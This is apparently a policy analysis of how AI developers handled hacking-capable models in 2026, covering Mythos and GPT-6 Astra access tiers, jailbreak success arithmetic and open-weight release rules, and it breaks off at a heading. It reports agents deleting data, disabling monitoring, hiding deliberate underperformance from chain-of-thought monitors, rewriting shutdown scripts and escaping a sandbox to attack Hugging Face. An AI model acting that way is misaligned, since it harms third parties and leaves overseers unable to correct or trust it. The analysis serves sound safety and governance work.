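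If that is right, the Amazon researchers had found a route with a high s and a u close to zero. They got past the safeguards but obtained nothing more useful to an attacker than several other models would have provided. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that recalling a product over such a narrow bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. The argument is strong on the evidence available, although most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter. Finding a bypass is also a reason to look for worse ones, even if the first reveals nothing dangerous.

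Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more ordinary coding work. The company also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. The first two scores measure uplift, and the other two help estimate how many attackers would get past the safeguards. A regulator with such a scale could have treated the Amazon finding as a successful bypass with little uplift.

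### Did defenders need a head start?

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it, even people who never had access to the model. The launch partners make operating systems, browsers and cloud services that billions of people use. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day flaws. Each flaw that the software's makers fix before attackers get a similar model lowers u for every later attacker.

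Fixing most of a program's flaws reduces the risk by a smaller proportion, because an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and an attacker with a capable model has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The attacker finds at least one about 99% of the time. If defenders fix 90, the attacker still succeeds about 40% of the time. Many owners also install updates late or never. InfoQ quotes a commenter who worries about hundreds of millions of embedded devices that are hard to update. A published fix can show attackers where to look for flaws in those devices.

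Protection was also unequal. The named partners were mostly large American companies, and a small hospital or a water company in another country had to wait for its suppliers to act. After the June suspension, US organisations regained Mythos 5 before foreign partners did. The $4 million for open-source security groups looks small compared with the $100 million in credits, given how much critical software depends on volunteers. The term "defensive" may also be used loosely. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes reports that Anthropic had placed engineers at the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. Those reports don't establish that the agency used Mythos Preview, but they make it harder to describe Anthropic's work with vetted users as purely protective.

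Other developers limited how long any head start could last. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the first version of Mythos Preview on AISI's range The Last Ones. If open-weight models keep their seven-month lag on AISI's ranges, an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's April level around November 2026. This weakens the case for permanent restriction, though a few months are still valuable if defenders use them. A count of the flaws found is not enough to judge how valuable those months are, because it doesn't show how many of the flaws vendors fixed, or how many users installed the fixes, before attackers had a comparable model.

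Some commenters quoted by InfoQ suspected other motives: the model might be too expensive to offer widely, or the warnings might be marketing. AISI's results rule out that the hacking ability was mere hype. Cost is harder to rule out as a motive, since Anthropic's public release came with a 60% price cut. The company could have been motivated by both safety and cost, and a restriction adopted partly to save computing power would still have reduced exposure.

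### The delays announced in November

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which followed up a September essay calling on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety projects.

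Press accounts differ on what the six weeks cover. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a model's release, whereas *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Rojas and Lotz, 2026) describes a delay to training. The confusion is understandable because Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. Separately, it had limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

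The pauses in release and internal use reduce exposure to models that already exist, but someone could still steal the weights. Delaying pretraining prevents theft, misuse and damage to the company's own systems because the model doesn't exist yet. This protection lasts only as long as the delay and doesn't cover models that other companies train in the meantime. Amodei said that Anthropic could wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. The company is also trying out a two-week wait before it uses a new frontier model to help train the next one.

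## GPT-6 Astra: public release of a model rated Critical

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began a public release of GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, and restricted only the most dangerous hacking work to a smaller group. Five months earlier, Anthropic had faced a similar choice and limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted defenders. OpenAI's decision assumes that a company can sell a model to the public while withholding some of its capabilities.

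### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its voluntary policy on severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The policy tracks three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement) and generally sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A Critical model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during its development, even if it never plans to release the model.

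Under the Critical rule, internal deployment also counts as exposure. A chemical company has similar duties when a substance can harm the workers who make it, because keeping the substance off the market protects customers but not those workers.

A model reaches the Critical cyber threshold if, without human help, it can produce working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems in use, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The 2025 text specifies a "tool-augmented" model for the first condition. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says in its summary of Astra's rating that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access".

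That phrase makes affordances part of the hazard rating. This is reasonable, since a model without tools can't attack anything. But the phrase doesn't specify which tools, and a much weaker model might qualify if its tools were good enough. OpenAI also lets business customers restrict Astra to approved websites and applications, which reduces what the model can reach in that company, but its rating stays Critical.

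The framework separates hazard from safeguards in its reports. One covers the model's capabilities, and another covers the safeguards and the risk that remains. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework says that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, so a Critical rating doesn't forbid release.

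### From August 7 to September 3

Two separate events slowed Astra down. In the first, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

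The second event was a set of test results for Astra itself. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. According to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

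By August 18 the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other Astra workloads. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new monitoring system. Staff are supposed to stop the work if the system raises a top-priority alert and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

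OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the safeguards were good enough for release, which began two days later. Twenty-seven days had passed since the first announcement.

Whether OpenAI followed its own policy is debatable. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI stopped only the work that failed its new security rules and continued the work that passed. That is defensible if the new rules amount to a Critical standard. The framework has a long appendix on what High safeguards and security should look like, but OpenAI's August and September announcements contain no equivalent for Critical, so outsiders have no standard to check Astra's safeguards against.

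The framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. On August 18, when Astra was already a candidate, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote the rule for Critical models before it knew what such a model would need, and had to fill in the details while building one.

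### The evidence for the rating

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have learned about these flaws in training, so the score is weak evidence of its ability. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and attacked through that. OpenAI built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on these than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-day flaws while attempting them.

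The best evidence comes from tests on widely used products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (AI agents that work on parts of the task). They supervised for safety but offered no hints. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser's protections and could run commands on the computer running it. The experts then noticed that this build lacked some of the public release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

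These results fit the first Critical condition well except for the word "many", since a browser and an operating system are only two targets. Irregular, the outside testing company, covered far more targets in FrontierCyber, its test on real products. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

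The difficulty labels on the other challenges deserve little weight. Irregular assigned them by predicting how hard each challenge would be, and Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges but only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Irregular had also switched off the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains attacks, in the test where the browser attack succeeded, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary browser.

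When OpenAI released Astra, the evidence that it could beat full production defences came mainly from OpenAI's own experts. The UK AI Security Institute's results on its Zero Energy range added outside evidence only in December. Rating the model Critical in September was still sensible, because a mistaken Critical rating would have delayed OpenAI by some weeks and annoyed some users, while a mistaken High rating would have let staff go on developing a more dangerous model under weaker controls.

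### Who can use Astra for what

OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 8, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the model's general availability to Amazon's cloud customers.

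Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the general version helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws but blocks the creation of exploits. OpenAI planned to open advanced security work first to a small group of testers, then to users of Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply to Daybreak for their teams. To use Blue, individuals must verify their identity and turn on stronger account security, because anyone who takes over an approved account also gets its access.

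OpenAI measured how much of a defender's work each version would complete:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Attacking a system to test its defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Access to Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion of exploit-writing tasks almost fortyfold. Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. These tests check whether safeguards interfere with legitimate work, so the standard version's low completion rates apply to people who ask openly. An attacker who disguises a request may succeed more often.

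OpenAI had already split GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rated High, in much the same way, into a restricted public version and a freer one for approved defenders. A further tier, Daybreak Red, has models trained specifically for security research, including a version of Sol called GPT-5.6-Cyber. Astra's Critical rating led OpenAI to apply controls during development, strengthen refusals, expand defenders' access more slowly, and monitor the public service for harmful actions that nobody requested. As a result, Astra's public version completes slightly fewer exploit-writing tasks than its predecessor, even though Astra is the more capable model.

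The limits also hinder defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that they would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies. An engineer at a small company who finds a possible flaw may be unable to check whether it is exploitable without first getting approval. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview was harsher for defenders, because those outside its partner programme could not use the model at all.

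OpenAI handled the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, similarly, rating it Critical and offering a less restricted version to approved security users. On September 22, OpenAI added two cheaper models to the family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both are rated High and have the safeguards it designed for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Does refusal lower the hazard or the exposure?

Refusal training changes the model itself but does not make it less hazardous, because the dangerous capabilities remain for anyone who manages to remove the refusals. Similarly, manufacturers add bitter or toxic substances to denatured alcohol to stop people drinking it, but the ethanol is still there for anyone who manages to remove them.

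The figures for Astra suggest that refusal should be counted as part of exposure, not hazard. The model completes either 2.4% or 92% of the same exploit-writing tasks depending on the user's access, so it must have the ability in both cases. A hazard should not change with the customer's account, but Astra's refusals do, because OpenAI trained it with an adjustable boundary that makes it refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

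The framework treats refusal in the same way, listing it among the safeguards. Testers are supposed to measure capability on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If they use the ordinary version, they have to correct for refusals, and the correction can be large. Astra scored 63.3% on 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting and hard-to-find practical knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High biological capability. When OpenAI counted every full or partial refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%. That is an upper bound, since Astra would presumably have got some of the questions it fully or partly refused wrong.

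Other kinds of training can lower the hazard. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, or gets a model to unlearn it, an attacker has less to extract. This would matter if someone stole Astra's weights, because the thief could train away the refusals fairly easily but would have to teach the model anything it truly didn't know.

### Ten attempts at 8.5%

Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% confidence intervals, 88.4% to 94.4% and 53.9% to 64.1%, don't overlap, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The choice of prompts may explain part of it, because OpenAI had other models write them specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which puts Sol at a disadvantage. The effect is clearest in biology, where Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk jailbreak prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. To check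 that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each test from an attacking model it had not used in training.

The test also left out the classifiers and other protections around the public service. It measures one layer of protection against a fixed list of prompts, whereas real attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

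1 − 0.915ⁿ

This gives an attacker a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts against Astra, and a 93% chance in thirty. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a failure rate of 41%, the chance in ten attempts is 99.5%. Astra's failure rate on a single attempt is just over a fifth of Sol's, but the attacker's chance over ten attempts is only about two-fifths lower.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose that half of all harmful requests can never get past the refusals, and that each attempt at the other half has a 17% chance of success, so the average is still 8.5%. Within ten attempts, an attacker would then succeed with 84% of the requests that can get through, or 42% of all requests. But an attacker who finds out what nearly worked has a better chance next time. Attackers can also share a reliable method, so other people's first attempts may succeed.

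Account bans reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each failed attempt carries a 20% risk of a ban, the chance of success within ten attempts drops from 59% to about 30%, because most attackers lose the account first. But an attacker who could open five accounts, and keep trying on each until they succeeded or were banned, would succeed about 85% of the time. How well bans work therefore depends on how hard it is for a banned person to return. The framework suggests testing this by measuring how many accounts testers can create without detection.

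The classifiers around the model also help. To use invented figures, if they independently stopped nine out of ten of the answers that got past Astra's refusals, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in ten attempts would be about 8%, even without any bans. The layers may not fail independently, though, because the same disguise could get a request past both. One harmful answer also usually falls far short of a working attack, which may need help at many stages.

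OpenAI ran tests that better simulate a persistent attacker. In one, attacking models adapt to Astra's replies over a conversation, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models. The number of attempts matters for other threats too. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack the model. The attacks' estimated success rate against Astra was also 8.5%, but over 15 attempts per scenario. If the attempts were independent, that would mean only about 0.6% per attempt.

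OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks against the model with its safeguards in place. One part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. It found some techniques that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private testing companies found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. OpenAI expects that any model of this kind probably has some jailbreaks that work across many requests, and aims to make them hard to find.

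All this is good evidence that s, the chance that the safeguards fail, is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it published only a summary of its internal safeguards report, with no estimate of how likely such harm still is. OpenAI has a reason to withhold details that could help attackers, but a probability would reveal much less to them.

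### Harm that nobody asks for

Refusals and bans are meant to stop people from misusing Astra, but OpenAI also had to consider whether the model might attack something on its own initiative. To estimate this propensity, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged 34 serious unauthorised actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Actions of this severity typically include deleting data without approval or disabling a monitoring system.

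Astra's rate is 0.063%, or about 630 flags per million tasks. OpenAI cautions that staff tasks differ from public use. Astra also showed signs of treating the task as a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still did better than Sol when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's output mentioned a possible test, although a model can treat a task as a test without writing that down.

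Propensity also depends on the instructions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions said nothing about the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled it out more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Nothing real was at risk, and Astra often considered that the targets might be fake. Even so, vague instructions may expose a user to much more risk than careful ones.

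Monitoring is meant to catch what training misses, but OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, Sol. The monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, and Astra is much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told each model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

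Monitors that can also see a model's actions do much better when the actions are plainly harmful. In one experiment where OpenAI told Astra to break into a system, they caught all of its attacks. Deliberate underperformance is harder to spot because a wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. OpenAI says it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. The models in its tests underperformed because OpenAI told them to. There is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed in its capability tests.

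The possibility that Astra deliberately underperformed in testing matters less for its cyber rating, which is already at the top of the scale, than for its lower ratings. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Those findings allow lighter safeguards, but they are reliable only if the model was trying during the tests.

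## Open-weight models: deciding when access cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026 because the model ran on computers it controlled. OpenAI can ban an account that misuses GPT-6 Astra for the same reason. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both powers. Its release decision has to account for everyone who might ever obtain a copy, because it can't correct a mistake by restricting access later.

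### Exposure after publication

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot recall those copies. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually took it down, but copies still circulate.

When someone downloads a model's weights, the classifiers and account checks around the hosted version stay on the company's servers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of policy proposals for open-weight models, warns that fine-tuning (further training) can get around the safeguards that do come with the download. Missing guardrails can matter even when nobody intends harm. The Chinese developer DeepSeek paid for an outside evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), but did not review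 or edit it. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the evaluators found that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without DeepSeek's guardrails and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads the weights should expect behaviour closer to the 40% figure unless they add their own guardrails.

Users of open weights also choose the tools, the permissions and the token budget. Any well-funded user of an open model can therefore set up the generous conditions in which AISI tests hacking ability.

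In the formula N × m × s × u, publishing a model's weights raises s, the chance that safeguards fail, close to 1, and the developer can no longer control N, the number of users. The invented service used earlier has ten million users, ten of whom attempt the harm each year. Its developer believes that u, the uplift, is zero, but learns after three months that it is 0.02. If the safeguards fail one time in ten, the service has by then caused an expected 0.005 extra harmful events, and the developer can shut it down. The same model released with open weights, with the same users and no safeguards, causes an expected 0.2 events a year, or 1 over five years, which is 200 times as many. Other conditions are likely to change over five years, so the true ratio could be much smaller, but the developer would have little influence over it.

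Much of the benefit of open weights comes from the same loss of control. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' data to a supplier, researchers can examine and alter it, and no company can cut off users' access. However, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that most of these models come without the training data or code that a stricter definition of open source requires, so outsiders can test a model thoroughly without knowing what data it was trained on.

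### Persistent chemicals

Toxicologists have dealt with irreversible exposure before. American manufacturers stopped making polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), once common in electrical equipment, in the 1970s, but people still take in small amounts with their food. Under REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, a substance that is both very persistent and very prone to build up in living tissue can count as a "substance of very high concern" even if nobody has shown that it is toxic, because by the time anyone discovered any harm, it would be too late to reduce the exposure. A developer could likewise require more evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering the same model as a hosted service, even if the test results are identical.

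In some respects a published model is harder to deal with than a PCB. Even persistent chemicals dilute and slowly break down, but copies of a model are exact and their number can grow. Users can also improve a model after release by fine-tuning it, connecting better tools or letting it work for longer, whereas a PCB's toxicity stays the same. A capability test before publication therefore measures only the initial hazard.

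Models are easier to manage than PCBs in another respect. People can absorb PCBs without anyone intending it, whereas a model does nothing until someone runs it, and misuse also requires someone who wants to do harm. An old model gives attackers less of an advantage once better ones are available, but it remains just as dangerous to an unprotected target.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how far an attacker could improve the models once they were published. The two models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Removing the refusals alone would have shown only what the model already knew, and an attacker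 with enough skill and money could also train it to do more.

They compared the altered versions of gpt-oss with two baselines. The altered versions did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with the best open-weight models from other developers, which anyone could already download, gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability available in open models, but not enough to advance it substantially. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

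Scoring below o3 shows that gpt-oss stayed below a capability threshold even when put to malicious use. It does not show that the release gave attackers nothing new, because they could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, behind its safeguards. Only the comparison with other open models helps show how much the release added to what attackers could already get.

The study improves considerably on testing a model as shipped, and OpenAI's researchers probably had better training methods than almost any attacker in 2025. But the weights will still be available in 2030, when attackers will have methods that nobody had in 2025. The worst-case estimate for gpt-oss therefore has to hold for as long as anyone finds the model useful, whereas an estimate for a hosted model needs to hold only until the next test.

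Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises this kind of reasoning as "a moving target" that is tied to companies' internal frameworks and not subject to outside oversight. It adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

Open models have improved a lot since OpenAI compared gpt-oss with them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites) in July 2026, and that Moonshot published the full weights on July 27. If OpenAI repeated the comparison today, a model far more dangerous than gpt-oss could pass.

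### Small increments and large totals

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already available. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) set out a method for estimating it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor specifies the threat, then asks how large the risk already is without open models and how well existing defences handle it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models increase the risk more than closed models or older tools such as search engines do, considers how easily people could defend against any new risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions.

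Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the misuse studies they examined left out some of these steps. They worked through the steps for two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, because similar tools existed and defenders could use them too. They judged it substantial for sexual images of real people made without consent, because open image generators made such images easy to produce and defences were weak. The judgement about software flaws is out of date after the hacking results of 2026, but the steps that led to it are still sound.

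Marginal risk stops critics from blaming a release for harm that would have happened anyway. The uplift term u follows the same logic.

The main objection is that small increments accumulate. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of success, and each new open model raises the current chance by a fifth. The first release adds 0.2 percentage points. The tenth adds about one point, bringing the chance to 6.2%. Each developer could truthfully say that its own release added about a point or less.

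Defenders of the method can reply that a developer is responsible only for its own decision. If nine models have already been released and nobody can recall them, withholding a tenth prevents only the risk that the tenth would add. This argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted services, because a company can withdraw an old hosted model, which lowers the baseline.

But the reply works only if the baseline consists of models that are already public. Suppose two companies have finished equally capable models, and publishing either one would cause an expected 0.2 harmful events a year, while publishing both would cause no more. Each company predicts that the other will publish and concludes that its own release adds nothing, so both publish and neither counts the 0.2. If either company's prediction had been wrong, its release would have caused all of the expected harm. A developer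 who leaves rivals' expected releases out of the baseline avoids this error, but will sometimes withhold a model without preventing any harm.

A second, fixed baseline deals with accumulation more directly. In the example of ten releases, if developers had also measured each model against the original 1% and refused to add more than three percentage points in total, they would have stopped after the seventh release. The chance was then 3.6%, and the eighth release would have raised it to 4.3%. A developer who may choose among baselines can usually find one that makes the added risk of a release look small. A fixed baseline also requires someone to set the limit, a decision developers can avoid when they use only marginal comparisons.

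### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which uses both kinds of baseline. The company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but said for the first time when it would not publish them. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (persuading or deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. DeepSeek approves hosted services and open weights separately, so it may approve a model for one but not the other.

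In each of the four areas, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It doesn't use overall rankings, because a model that is mediocre on average could still lead in one dangerous area.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Before DeepSeek publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard evaluation |
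| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Red-line analysis, mitigations, consideration of a phased release, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the guardrails of its hosted service. This is the right version to test because it is closer to what people will download. But if the testers don't modify the weights, the test is still milder than OpenAI's, because the model's trained refusals can lower its score.

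The tiers measure marginal risk, so a model's tier can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose a new DeepSeek model scores 60 on a hacking test, while the best open model scores 55 and the best closed model 80. This puts DeepSeek's model in L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 65, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs a red-line analysis. That is reasonable if the only concern is what the release adds, but it also allows the least careful developer to lower the requirements for DeepSeek.

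The red lines are meant to set the fixed limit. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha, reports that DeepSeek bases them on a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework has five red lines across the four areas. It defines them by the deployment environment and the source of the threat as well as the capability that enables it, so they are closer to risk thresholds than to capability thresholds. The article also reports that DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by December 4, so DeepSeek's commitment to the text is uncertain.

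According to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a detailed account of the policy, DeepSeek also plans to record each release's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk. Its risk estimates cover severity, likelihood, and uncertainty and its sources as well. If DeepSeek applies this seriously, the cumulative record addresses much of the accumulation objection, but only for models that get a full estimate and only if someone acts when the total grows too large.

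### A safety margin without a number

DeepSeek's documented margin for L3 models resembles the safety factor that toxicologists apply when they divide a harmless animal dose by 100, but it has no fixed number that outsiders can check. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not commit to publishing its full analyses for the most capable models. Only DeepSeek can therefore check whether its margin was large enough. The ethics committee that approves the release consists of at least seven of the company's own staff, including people from the product and operations teams, and outside experts may join when the company thinks it necessary.

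A developer could calculate and publish a model's safety margin as the increase in tokens an attacker would need to reach the red line. Suppose that a model without guardrails completes 50% of a simulated network attack with 100 million tokens, that it gains ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and that the red line is at 80%. The model is then 30 points short, so an attacker would need 1,000 times as many tokens. These figures are invented, and in practice the gain from each tenfold increase varies.

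This margin can shrink as technology improves, unlike a toxicological one. A factor of 100 for a herbicide still holds ten years later, unless new data show the original studies were wrong. But if better tools and cheaper computing make an attacker's money go ten times as far each year, a margin of 1,000 lasts three years. The operator of a hosted service could test again in the second year and add safeguards. For published weights, the margin on the day of release has to cover all later improvement, so the developer needs to say how many years it should last.

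If the margin is too small, the developer can still lower the hazard. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's options include pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous capability. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models. Removing a capability suits open weights better than refusal training does, but it also takes the capability away from defenders, and programming and hacking require many of the same skills.

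### Assessing exposure before an irreversible release

An exposure assessment for a hosted model can rely partly on access rules, but one for an open-weight model consists almost entirely of forecasts, starting with how widely the model will spread. Size makes some difference to that spread. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many people own, while the larger one needs a data-centre chip. But people compress large models to fit smaller machines, and hosting companies rent out access to models that are still too large. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of Chinese open-weight models and urges policymakers to study in detail how people deploy them. Download counts are a poor substitute for such study, because one user may download a model many times and another may pass on copies that nobody counts.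 They also don't measure users' intent, which is important because a few capable attackers matter more than a million ordinary users.

The forecast also includes the state of defences, the part that people can still change after publication. A hacking model does less damage where companies install updates promptly and watch their networks, and biological advice is less useful where suppliers check who is ordering controlled materials. The developer usually controls none of this. According to DeepSeek, one benefit of open weights is that defenders can run the models locally and build security tools with them. This does help, but mainly organisations with the staff to do it.

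The developer still controls the release date. Suppose that if the model were published now, the expected rate of harmful events would start at 0.2 per year and halve every year as defences improved. The expected total over the model's life would be 0.2 / ln 2, or about 0.29. Waiting six months would reduce it to about 0.20, provided defences improved at the same rate during the wait. They may not if defenders need the model to find weaknesses in their systems, which is an argument for giving them hosted access first.

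A period of hosted use can also reveal what tests missed. If a model has a 5% chance of an undetected dangerous capability, and six months of monitored use would expose it 60% of the time, the chance of publishing a dangerous model falls from 5% to 2%. But attackers who expect the weights to be published soon might wait for them, which would make the hosted period look safer than what follows. The wait is also less useful if a competitor publishes a comparable model in the meantime. A developer who plans to wait six months therefore needs to estimate when the next open model will arrive. That could be soon, since open models are about seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's hacking ranges.

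## Capability tests that reached real organisations

Developers run capability tests to learn about a hazard before they decide how far to expose people to it. In July 2026, two hacking tests themselves exposed people and companies outside them, when AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer.

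### The attack on Hugging Face

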